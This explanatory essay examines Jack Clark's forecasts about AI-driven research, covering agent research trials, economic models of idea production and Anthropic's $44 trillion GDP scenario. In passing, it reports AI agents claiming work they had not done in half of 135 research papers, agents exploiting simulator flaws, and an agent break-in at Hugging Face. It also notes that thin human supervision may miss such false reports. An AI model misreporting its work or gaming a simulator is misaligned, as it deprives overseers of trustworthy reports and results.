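Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues left more of the decisions to AI in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

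The agents did all the engineering without help, and at first proposed research directions similar to the authors'. But they rejected their own hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The human reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

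Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the team disagrees about the cause. Some members think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they committed to early conclusions and could not make use of criticism. If the second group is right, creativity is not enough for Clark's argument, because an agent could have plenty of original ideas and still fail at AI research by not knowing when to start again. The reviews give some support to their view, since the highest mark either paper received was 3 out of 4, for originality.

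Anthropic has some evidence that AI's judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It then had various Claude models suggest a next step, and another Claude, which could see how the session ended, chose between each suggestion and what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64 percent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The 64 percent does not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because it covers only moments when they had chosen poorly. The progress from one model to the next is more informative.

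### Why the results differ

These findings are less contradictory than they look, because people supplied different parts of the research:

| Test | What people supplied | What the AI had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's speed test | Working code and a way to time it | Make the code faster | 52 times faster |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A problem, data and a score | Choose experiments and learn from them | 2.30 times as efficient as the best experts |
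| Owen and Bye | The goal of a better training technique | Invent the technique | 15 percent of the human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Decide what would answer it, and answer it | Two clear rejections |

The age of the models explains only part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.8, whose papers the reviewers rejected, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, not far behind the best experts. The same model could therefore do nearly as well as a leading researcher when it had a score to improve, but fail badly when it had to decide for itself what counted as a good result.

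A score helps an agent catch mistakes before they do much damage, as a proof checker does in mathematics. Without a score, a bad decision on the first day can ruin the next five days of work, and the agent gets no sign that it has gone wrong. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar pattern in an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who let agents improve the training of a small model. The changes that worked were mostly small adjustments to settings. One improvement was closer to luck than discovery, since it came from changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the process.

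Small adjustments can still be valuable. Clark described in his newsletter how the Chinese company Zhipu used an agent to prepare a new model for release. Engineers set the objectives, the agent proposed and made changes to the code, and in less than two weeks the system could handle three times as much work. He also reported that one researcher at the startup Mirendil had trained a large language model in three and a half months with AI's help, a job he thought would have taken a team of ten or more a year earlier. People still directed the work in both cases.

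So the disagreement is mostly about how much of AI progress comes from work with a clear score. Anthropic thinks most of it does, and that progress would therefore compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid gains in efficiency and speed, but not broad recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that progress has doubled supports Anthropic's view, but less than it seems to, because METR measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers, where both sides expect AI to help most.

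### Clark's forecasts

In September 2025, Clark wrote on X that "powerful AI" as Amodei had described it could probably be built by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. Amodei meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. With a few weeks left in 2026, the forecast looks right for mathematics but premature for AI research, given the rejected papers and the failure to match one human training method. But Clark said only that such a system could be built, so an unreleased model might still fulfill his forecast without outsiders knowing.

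The June paper predicted that AI might manage tasks that take a skilled person days before the end of 2026. This was a safe prediction, because METR had already found that Mythos Preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours, or two working days, with a 50 percent chance of success. The paper's next prediction, weeks-long tasks in 2027, is bolder but may be hard to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

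Clark first put full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's extreme scenario would probably require, at the end of 2028. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) supported that date with benchmarks such as SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs and on which Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent. That score is good evidence of coding ability but not of the ability to direct research, and Clark acknowledged at the time that AI had not yet shown transformative creativity. In October he moved the most likely date to 2027, citing AI's breakthroughs in mathematics and its scores on TasteVal.

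TasteVal found no new ideas in any of the submissions it checked, which Clark's summary of the benchmark left out. It is therefore weak evidence that AI has become more creative, but better evidence that many small improvements will speed up progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the chance that better research taste alone would set off runaway improvement rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because the calculation assumes that a trend from eight small problems also holds at the largest AI companies.

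METR's assessment, published after Clark changed his forecast, supports the earlier date more directly. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But the trend he extrapolated comes from research that people still direct, so it cannot show when AI will be able to direct research itself. The rejected papers suggest this was still some way off in the summer of 2026.

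Clark also expects models to come close to the maximum score on ProgramBench by the end of 2027, a forecast that will be easier to check. In this test, models try to rebuild 200 pieces of software, working from the finished program and its documentation. Every model scored zero when the test came out in May 2026, but by the autumn Claude Opus 5.5 had fully rebuilt 18.5 percent of the programs.

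## Whether a billion virtual scientists would speed up discovery

Clark told the IMF that "good ideas are getting harder to find", and that AI could change this by giving the world's 10 million scientists a billion virtual ones to direct. With his numbers, economists' standard equation for how research effort turns into ideas gives a very large speedup if research consists only of thinking, but a small one if half of it is physical work that thinking cannot replace.

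### Why discoveries need more and more researchers

The finding that Clark relied on comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the rate of technological progress divided by the research effort spent on it. If 1,000 researchers once raised crop yields by 2 percent a year and it now takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three quarters. Bloom and his co-authors count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their count also reflects spending on equipment.

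Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by 6 or 7 percent a year. Van Reenen (2017), one of the co-authors, reported in a brief with the same title that research productivity falls by about 5 percent a year for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. At 5 percent a year, research productivity halves in about 14 years.

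The decline was steeper at publicly traded firms, at about 10 percent a year, according to *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford University press release. For the economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

Some economists object to these figures because they measure progress in percentages. An essay published by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year, which was growth of 1.5 percent when an acre produced 100 bushels but only 1 percent when it produced 150. By Bloom's measure, research productivity fell by a third, although each year's research added as much to yields as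 before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, also asked why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bushels may be the better measure for judging whether agricultural research is worth the money, but Bloom's measure suits Clark's question because he was talking about economic growth, which is measured as a percentage.

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object to dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that can raise productivity for years, and some of that knowledge loses its value, for example when a pest adapts to a resistant crop. The delay can distort the figures for any one year, but it cannot easily explain a decades-long decline in growth per researcher, because the number of researchers was rising earlier too, and their work should have sped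 up growth by now. The loss of old knowledge is a better explanation, since a larger stock needs more research just to maintain it.

Neither objection changes the fact that research effort has risen enormously without speeding up growth. That supports Clark's account of the problem but weakens the case for his solution. If 18 times as many researchers only kept chips improving at the old pace, 100 times as many will not make discovery 100 times faster.

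### Ten million scientists and a billion copies

Clark's figure of 10 million scientists, which he credited to UNESCO, is about right. In its 2021 science report, UNESCO counted almost 8.9 million researchers in 2018, up nearly 14 percent in four years. At that pace, the total would have passed 10 million around 2022. UNESCO counts in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one, and it includes company engineers as well as academic scientists.

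The billion virtual scientists are hypothetical, and Clark did not say what running them would cost. As a rough guide, GPT-6 Astra did about a day of expert work on the physics benchmark TheoPhysEval for just under $3. At that rate, a billion virtual scientists each doing one such day's work every day would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly what the United States spends on all its research. The cost may soon be much lower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every year.

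Supervision may be harder to provide. If 10 million people direct a billion virtual scientists, each person has 100 to supervise and, in an eight-hour day, less than five minutes for each. With the 10 billion that Clark also mentioned, each person has less than 30 seconds for each. He acknowledged that the world already has too few scientists to oversee the work. Five minutes a day may not be enough to catch an agent that reports work it has not done, as agents did in half of the 135 research papers that Lee and colleagues examined.

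The calculations below ignore this problem, and they assume that a virtual scientist is as good as a human one. Both assumptions favor Clark.

### What a hundredfold increase would do

Economists usually describe the production of ideas with this equation:

new ideas = ν × R^λ × A^φ

- **A** is the stock of existing ideas, or the level of technology.
- **R** is research effort.
- **λ** (lambda) describes how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, it takes four times as many.
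- **φ** (phi) is positive if existing ideas help the search for new ones and negative if they get in the way.
- **ν** (nu) is a constant that sets the scale.

Dividing new ideas by A gives the growth rate. A constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate only if φ is 1, and Bloom's data suggest that it is much lower. Anthropic's economists used those data in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the $44 trillion figure, and set λ at 1 and φ at −1.86. (Charles Jones co-wrote both this study and Bloom's paper.) With these values, keeping the stock of ideas growing at the same rate after it doubles takes about seven times as much research spending.

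Going from 10 million researchers to a billion multiplies R by 100. At first the growth rate also rises a hundredfold. But every new idea makes the next one harder to find, so growth slows until it is back at its old rate, with a permanently larger stock of ideas. The size of the final gain depends on λ / (1 − φ), which is 1 / 2.86, or about 0.35. This is the long-run elasticity of ideas with respect to research: 1 percent more research eventually means 0.35 percent more ideas. For Clark's example:

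100^0.35 ≈ 5

The stock of ideas therefore ends up about 5 times as large as it would otherwise be. With ten billion virtual scientists, it would be about 11 times as large.

Korinek and colleagues estimated the 0.35 for research spending, so it applies only approximately to the number of researchers. The figure for researchers, also based on Bloom's data, is 1 / 3.1, or about 0.32. Ideas are measured here by total factor productivity, which rises when output grows by more than added labor and capital explain. With this figure, total factor productivity would end up 4.4 times as high.

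Under the same equation, more researchers do not automatically lead to a singularity. Suppose machines do all the research and their number grows in proportion to A. Then A can replace R, and with λ at 1 the equation becomes the one that Aghion and colleagues used, apart from the constant. It produces a singularity only if φ is above zero, and at −1.86 growth slows. To prevent that slowdown, research effort would have to grow much faster than technology itself.

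The estimates come from a period when research effort doubled about every 13 years. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings at once, so the same equation may not hold. Anthropic's economists did not model an increase that large. In their extreme scenario, AI raises research spending only as much as it raises GDP, and the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger by 2030.

### Duplicated effort

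Two laboratories that unknowingly test the same compound learn little more than one would. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes", and it could be worse among copies of one AI system. Clark told his audience that every scientist would supervise "like-minded experts", but researchers who think alike tend to try the same things. But copies have an advantage over people, because they can share results almost immediately and avoid repeating a failed experiment.

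The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated λ for swarms, which are groups of AI agents working on a task in parallel. Clark (2026) described the analysis in *Import AI 475*, twelve days before the lecture. Ord found that using ten times as many agents has about the same effect as letting a single agent generate 3 to 5 times as much text, which implies a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. In one comparison, four agents needed about twice as much text in total as one agent to perform equally well, but they could in theory finish in half the time because each wrote only half as much.

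If the same λ applied to science, 100 times as many researchers would at first produce ideas only 9 to 25 times as fast. A lower λ delays the gain but does not reduce its final size, because the elasticity of 0.35 comes from comparing past growth in research with past growth in ideas and so already reflects duplication among human researchers. The table shows the stock of ideas as a multiple of what it would have been without the virtual scientists. It assumes that they all start work at once and that ideas would otherwise grow by 1.67 percent a year, the rate in Anthropic's study.

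| Years after the virtual scientists start | No duplication (λ = 1) | Duplication as in swarms (λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Eventually | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The full gain would take many decades, but much of it would come early. The first ten years would bring more than 80 years' worth of ordinary progress, or more than 60 after allowing for duplicated work. If research required only thinking, Clark would be right to expect a drastic acceleration.

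Ord's estimate may not apply to science as a whole. His agents worked together on single tasks, whereas a billion virtual scientists could work on millions of problems and get in each other's way less often. Swarms may also do relatively better on long tasks. A single agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, and beyond that limit it has to work from summaries of its earlier work. In an online comment, Ord suggested that swarms might become competitive at that point, though their members also rely on summaries of each other's work.

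Clark thinks the returns from swarms could rise as agents learn to coordinate, and gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of agents achieving more together than separately. The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that large numbers of parallel agents will make AI dramatically more capable (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam, 2026). Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

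### Physical work

The calculation so far treats research as if it were all thinking. Suppose instead that half of research is thinking and half is physical work, such as running experiments, and that AI speeds up only the thinking. The result depends on how easily thinking can replace physical work, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 means that it is a poor replacement. If thinking and physical work both start at 1, the amount of research is:

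research = 1 / (0.5 / thinking + 0.5 / physical work)

With 100 times as much thinking and the same amount of physical work, this gives 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5), or just under twice as much research. Even infinite thinking would only double research. Similarly, if a project takes five months of thinking and five months in the laboratory, making the thinking 100 times faster shortens the project from 10 months to 5.05.

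In the ideas equation, doubling research eventually makes the stock of ideas about 27 percent larger, while multiplying research by 100 makes it 5 times as large. With doubled research, the first ten years bring about 17 years' worth of ordinary progress, even if no work is duplicated.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 for tasks across the whole economy, based partly on a study of broad groups of occupations. Other published estimates are above 1. The elasticity for research could be different, so the table shows how much research a hundredfold rise in thinking would produce under other assumptions.

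| Share of research that is physical work | Thinking is a poor replacement (elasticity 0.5) | Thinking is a better replacement (elasticity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times | 100 times |
| 10 percent | 9.2 times | 63 times |
| 50 percent | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 90 percent | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |

Mathematics needs almost no physical work, so it can gain nearly the full hundredfold. But if even a tenth of research is physical work that thinking cannot easily replace, more than nine tenths of the potential gain disappears.

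In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect a backlog of untested hypotheses to build up in laboratories as the cost of producing hypotheses approaches zero. Computers have already predicted millions of new crystal structures, but someone still has to make the materials and measure them. Testing some physics theories requires a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, which takes years to build and which many teams already want to use.

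Medicine is harder still. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, a trend researchers call Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). One reason is that a new drug has to improve on existing ones, so past success makes further success harder, much as a negative φ implies. Clinical trials also need volunteers, who are in limited supply. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could worsen this shortage by designing treatments for narrower groups of patients, which would leave each trial with fewer people to recruit from.

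AI research is also physically limited by the supply of chips. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, AI companies lack computing power for experiments more than researchers. It quotes a Google Gemini researcher who guessed that the program would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. Virtual scientists run on chips too, so every copy leaves less capacity for experiments. The magazine concluded that a company should not run any copies of an AI researcher whose ideas were only as good as those of its best people.

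AI companies have not followed this advice. OpenAI's research organization already logs far more agent work than human work, probably because agents save people time on coding even when their ideas are no better than people's. But a company that wanted a million virtual AI researchers would still have to decide how many experiments to give up to run them.

Clark acknowledged the main limits. He cited the shortage of laboratories and warned the IMF that "an avalanche of new proposed drugs" would be of little use if doctors could test only a handful. His requests to governments follow from these limits. But he did not say how much they would reduce the benefit of a billion virtual scientists, and in the illustration above they remove nearly all of it.

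### Ways around the limits

Forethought's paper makes the most detailed case that discovery will speed up enormously anyway. It starts from the growth in AI research effort. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5 times a year, and each unit of it could do about 10 times as much work as a year earlier. Together, these trends make the number of AI researchers that companies could run 25 times larger every year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent.

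Forethought estimates that a century of technological progress in ten years would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade. Once AI contributes as much research effort as people do, the total would grow about 10-million-fold in ten years, even if AI's growth slowed sharply to fivefold a year. Clark's hundredfold increase is much smaller than both figures.

The paper argues that physical work will hold research back but will not prevent a century of progress in a decade. Overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow ones in medicine. Scientists could draw on the equivalent of millions of years of thought to plan the most informative experiments and analyze the data. They could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and build robots to run the rest.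 Unlike a person, one AI system could be an expert in many fields and work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

The argument about averages is true but less reassuring than it sounds. When one part of the economy becomes very productive, its products get cheaper and its share of output shrinks. Inference Magazine notes that agriculture has fallen from 90 percent of output to 0.8 percent. If the same happens to fast-moving fields of research, growth will increasingly depend on the slow ones. Most of Clark's audience would also be disappointed if mathematics advanced by a century and medicine did not advance at all.

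Better planning can make experiments more productive. In the figures that Jayatunga and colleagues collected, only 4 of 10 AI-discovered drugs passed phase 2 trials. If AI chose drugs well enough that 8 of 10 passed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many successes without any trial running faster. But even if every drug passed, there would be only 2.5 times as many successes.

Old data and simulations have limits too. Hospital records can show that patients who took a drug recovered more often, but not necessarily that the drug caused this. Simulations leave things out, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's flaws. They recommend using simulations to discard bad ideas before an experiment, not to replace the experiment. Claude Opus 5.5's confident errors about the heated plate are a small example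 of what can go wrong.

Robots are a more direct solution because they increase the amount of physical work that can be done. If laboratories in the 50 percent illustration doubled their capacity, a hundredfold rise in thinking would produce almost 4 times as much research instead of 2. AI systems are not yet reliable enough to run such laboratories alone. Clark reported on SciUniverse, a test of 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded 45.3 percent of the time.

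To allow for all the physical limits, Forethought assumes that making a century of progress in ten years would take about 10 times as much additional thinking as its basic model suggests. Whether that is enough depends on the elasticity. If half of research is again assumed to be physical, an elasticity of 1 means that a 10-million-fold rise in thinking would increase research about 3,000-fold, about five times the 600-fold increase that Forethought says is necessary. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of thinking would be enough by itself, and the world would also need at least 300 times as much physical research capacity within the decade. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the elasticity, which neither Forethought nor Google DeepMind's researchers have measured for research.

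The number probably differs between fields, and it can change when someone invents a better instrument. Sequencing a human genome is physical work, yet its cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude because engineers found ways to read many pieces of DNA at once. They have much less to improve in a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

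## How the $44 trillion figure is calculated

The $44 trillion figure comes from a working paper by the Anthropic Institute, the part of Anthropic that Clark leads. In it, Korinek and colleagues calculated how large the US economy would be at the start of 2030 if AI took over a given share of the work people do now. In the scenario Clark cited, nearly all of the gain comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply and from a huge increase in capital (the machines, buildings and software that businesses use). Faster discovery, the main subject of his lecture, accounts for only about 2 percent of the gain.

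### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The economists treat every job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse draws blood, charts patients' vital signs and orders supplies for the ward, to take an example from the scenario explorer, the interactive tool that Anthropic published with the paper. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can affect other tasks in two ways:

- *Augmentation:* A person still does the task but gets more done, as when AI helps the nurse draft discharge instructions.
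- *Automation:* AI does the task alone, as when it orders the supplies. The money that used to pay for the nurse's time now goes to the owners of the machines.

The calculation needs both the share of tasks that AI can affect and how often people use it for those tasks, because AI does not take over a task everywhere at once. For example, lawyers might give AI 60 out of 100 contract reviews and do the other 40 themselves. Korinek and colleagues weight each task by the wages paid for it, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a receptionist's.

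In the model, AI directly affects only the *cognitive occupations*, which are the management, professional, sales and office jobs that make up 62.4 percent of US employment. Builders, cooks and truck drivers are in the other group. The division is rough. For example, the paper counts nurses as cognitive workers, although Anthropic names nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into because AI affects it less.

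Cognitive work is a poor replacement for physical work. An architect with AI may design houses much faster, but someone still has to build them. The economists set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, the same low value as in the example of a billion virtual scientists without enough laboratories. This limits how much AI can add to output and raises the pay of people whose work AI cannot do.

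### Three sets of assumptions

The scenarios differ in their inputs to this model. The first column shows the economists' estimates for mid-2026, and the others show their assumptions for the start of 2030.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
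| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work (log) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Same gain in percent | 35 to 57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that is automation | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Some evidence supports the starting values. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude at work. The 10 percent is a judgment based on Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because firms that use AI still do most of their work without it. The gains per task reflect field trials and the experience of leading firms, and they already differ between the three scenarios in 2026.

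Nobody can measure the values for 2030, so the economists assumed them. The extreme scenario requires AI's share of all work to rise about 21-fold in three and a half years, whereas in the modest scenario it roughly triples. By 2030, AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, people use it three times as often for those tasks, and the gain from each use is 2.7 times as large. These differences multiply, so the effect on GDP is about 20 times as large.

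| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | 33.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity (TFP) above the no-AI path | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
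| Stock of ideas above the no-AI path | – | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages against the no-AI path | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages against the no-AI path | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario amounts to an extra ten months of ordinary growth. Even the substantial scenario's 5.4 percent growth rate is higher than the 4.7 percent that the US economy reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

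Clark gave the IMF two conditions for the extreme scenario, broad abilities and quick adoption, but it also requires AI to more than double productivity on the tasks it does. In September he had doubted that adoption would be quick. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test...* quotes him as expecting the technology to become "really, really good" but to enter the economy "more slowly" than people think. This suggests that Clark did not consider the scenario he presented in Bangkok the most likely one, though it does not make the calculation wrong.

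Charles Jones, one of the paper's economists, had also argued that summer that AI would add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

### From 30 percent of the work to $44.4 trillion

In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50 percent of tasks and people use it 60 percent of the time, so it does 0.50 × 0.60 = 30 percent of all work. All of this work is in the cognitive occupations, so AI does 0.30 / 0.624 = 48 percent of cognitive work and people do the other 52 percent. Anthropic's description of the scenario could mislead readers about this split. Anthropic writes that AI autonomously does "nearly all" of the knowledge tasks it is good at, which refers to the 90 percent automation share and not to AI's share of all cognitive work.

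The gain of 0.80 is a natural logarithm, so a dollar spent on a task buys about 2.2 times as much as before (e^0.80 ≈ 2.2). A contract review that used to cost $100 now costs about $45.

The next step is to find what these savings do for the whole economy. Labor accounts for 60 percent of all costs, and AI takes over only work that people used to do, so:

TFP gain ≈ labor share × share of work done with AI × gain per task

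0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.144, or about 15.5 percent

This first-order figure is accurate only when the changes are small. As a task gets cheaper, it makes up a smaller part of total costs, so further savings on it matter less. Suppose the economy spends $100, of which $40 goes to capital and $60 to labor. AI takes over 30 percent of the labor and cuts its cost from $18 to about $8. If people keep buying everything in the same proportions, the bill falls to about $90, and $100 now buys 11 percent more. People gain a little extra by buying more of what AI has made cheaper, which brings the total gain to 13.0 percent with the paper's elasticity of 0.5. Slightly faster discovery raises it to 13.4 percent in the exact solution.

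That leaves most of the 32 percent increase in GDP unexplained. Much of the rest comes from additional capital, because machines have to do the work that people used to do. Economists usually divide a change in output into three parts, all in logarithms:

output gain ≈ TFP gain + capital share × capital gain + labor share × employment gain

Using the average of each income share with and without AI, the extreme scenario gives:

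0.126 + 0.47 × 0.447 − 0.53 × 0.088 ≈ 0.29, or about 34 percent

This is close to the exact 32.4 percent. The capital term (0.21) is larger than the productivity term (0.126). The last term is negative because more people are out of work.

In the model, the capital stock is normally about 3.5 times annual output, so without AI it would be about $117 trillion in 2030. A 56 percent increase would therefore cost about $66 trillion, or nearly two years of the country's output. Spread over three and a half years, that would be about $19 trillion a year on top of normal investment. Cheaper chips could reduce the cost, and foreign investors could pay part of it. But Korinek and colleagues do not model how people decide to save, so their calculation does not show where the money would come from.

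They instead assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental rate, which is what businesses pay to use capital. They acknowledge that this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. Their reason is that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two with money from around the world. The size of the economy in 2030 depends heavily on this assumption:

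| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in its rental rate | Extra capital | GDP above the no-AI path | GDP, trillions | Average wage against the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.5% | 21.3% | $40.7 | −9.2% |
| 3% (used for Clark's figure) | 56.3% | 32.4% | $44.4 | +9.7% |
| 6% | 67.1% | 37.2% | $46.0 | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | 82.2% | 43.3% | $48.1 | +30.1% |

GDP could be almost $4 trillion lower or higher than Clark's figure with the same AI used just as widely. If capital is scarce enough, the average worker is worse off than without AI.

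The percentages in the table compare GDP with the no-AI path, on which the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Axios published the values in dollars. GDP was about $31 trillion in January 2026. In January 2030, it would be $33.56 trillion without AI and $44.44 trillion in the extreme scenario. The $44.44 trillion figure is therefore 32 percent above the no-AI path and 43 percent above GDP in January 2026. The second percentage is larger because it includes the growth of about 8 percent expected over the four years without AI (1.083 × 1.324 ≈ 1.43). The paper also gives an increase of 40 percent, measured from mid-2026. All these figures are in 2025 prices, so they exclude inflation.

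"By 2030" also means the very beginning of that year, little more than three years after Clark's lecture. The economists assume that the use of AI follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it approaches a maximum. Their curves imply these shares of all work done with AI:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
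| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent in 2029 because AI takes over another 13 percent of the economy's work that year. Cognitive work makes up 62.4 percent of the total, so after 2030 only about 32 percent would be left for AI to take over, enough for two and a half more years at that pace. Nothing in the model would keep growth at 15 percent a year, the rate at which Anthropic notes that an economy doubles every four and a half years. The model describes one very large shift of work from people to machines, whereas Clark spoke of "singularity-esque conditions".

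The scenarios in the table can also be tested early, because by the start of 2028 AI would be doing more than three times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The largest differences in GDP come later. Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains were growing.

### What happens to workers

Clark's prepared text omitted the extreme scenario's effect on workers. In that scenario, the economy produces almost $11 trillion a year more than it would without AI, but workers as a group earn about $20 trillion either way. The whole gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than it would be without AI.

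The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls from 60 to 45 percent. AI does 30 percent of the work, and 90 percent of that is automation, so machines take over tasks that once earned workers about 16 percent of national income. They do them more cheaply, for about 11 percent, which raises capital's share from 40 to about 51 percent. Capital is also scarcer and earns a higher return, which adds about 4 points. In the substantial scenario, the labor share drops by just 4 points in four years. Korinek and colleagues point out that the US labor share fell only slightly more than that in the four decades after 1980.

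Sixty percent is a conventional starting value for workers' share, but Axios reported that the share had fallen to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but a lower starting value would also reduce the benefit of AI, because the cognitive work it makes cheaper would be a smaller part of total costs. Using 0.53 instead of 0.60 would lower the first-order productivity gain from 0.144 to 0.127.

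The average wage rises by 9.7 percent relative to the no-AI path, but cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, and slightly less than they did in mid-2026. Other workers earn 33.6 percent more than they would without AI. People in a richer economy want more houses, repairs and meals, and AI does not help anyone supply them, so employers compete for the workers who can.

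The number of cognitive jobs falls by 21.5 percent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Many of them would have to change occupation. According to 第一财经, a Chinese business news outlet that reported the explorer's results, 13.5 percent of all workers lose their knowledge-work jobs in the extreme scenario. That total consists of the 5.2 percent of all workers who have moved to another kind of job by 2030 and the 8.3 percent who have not.

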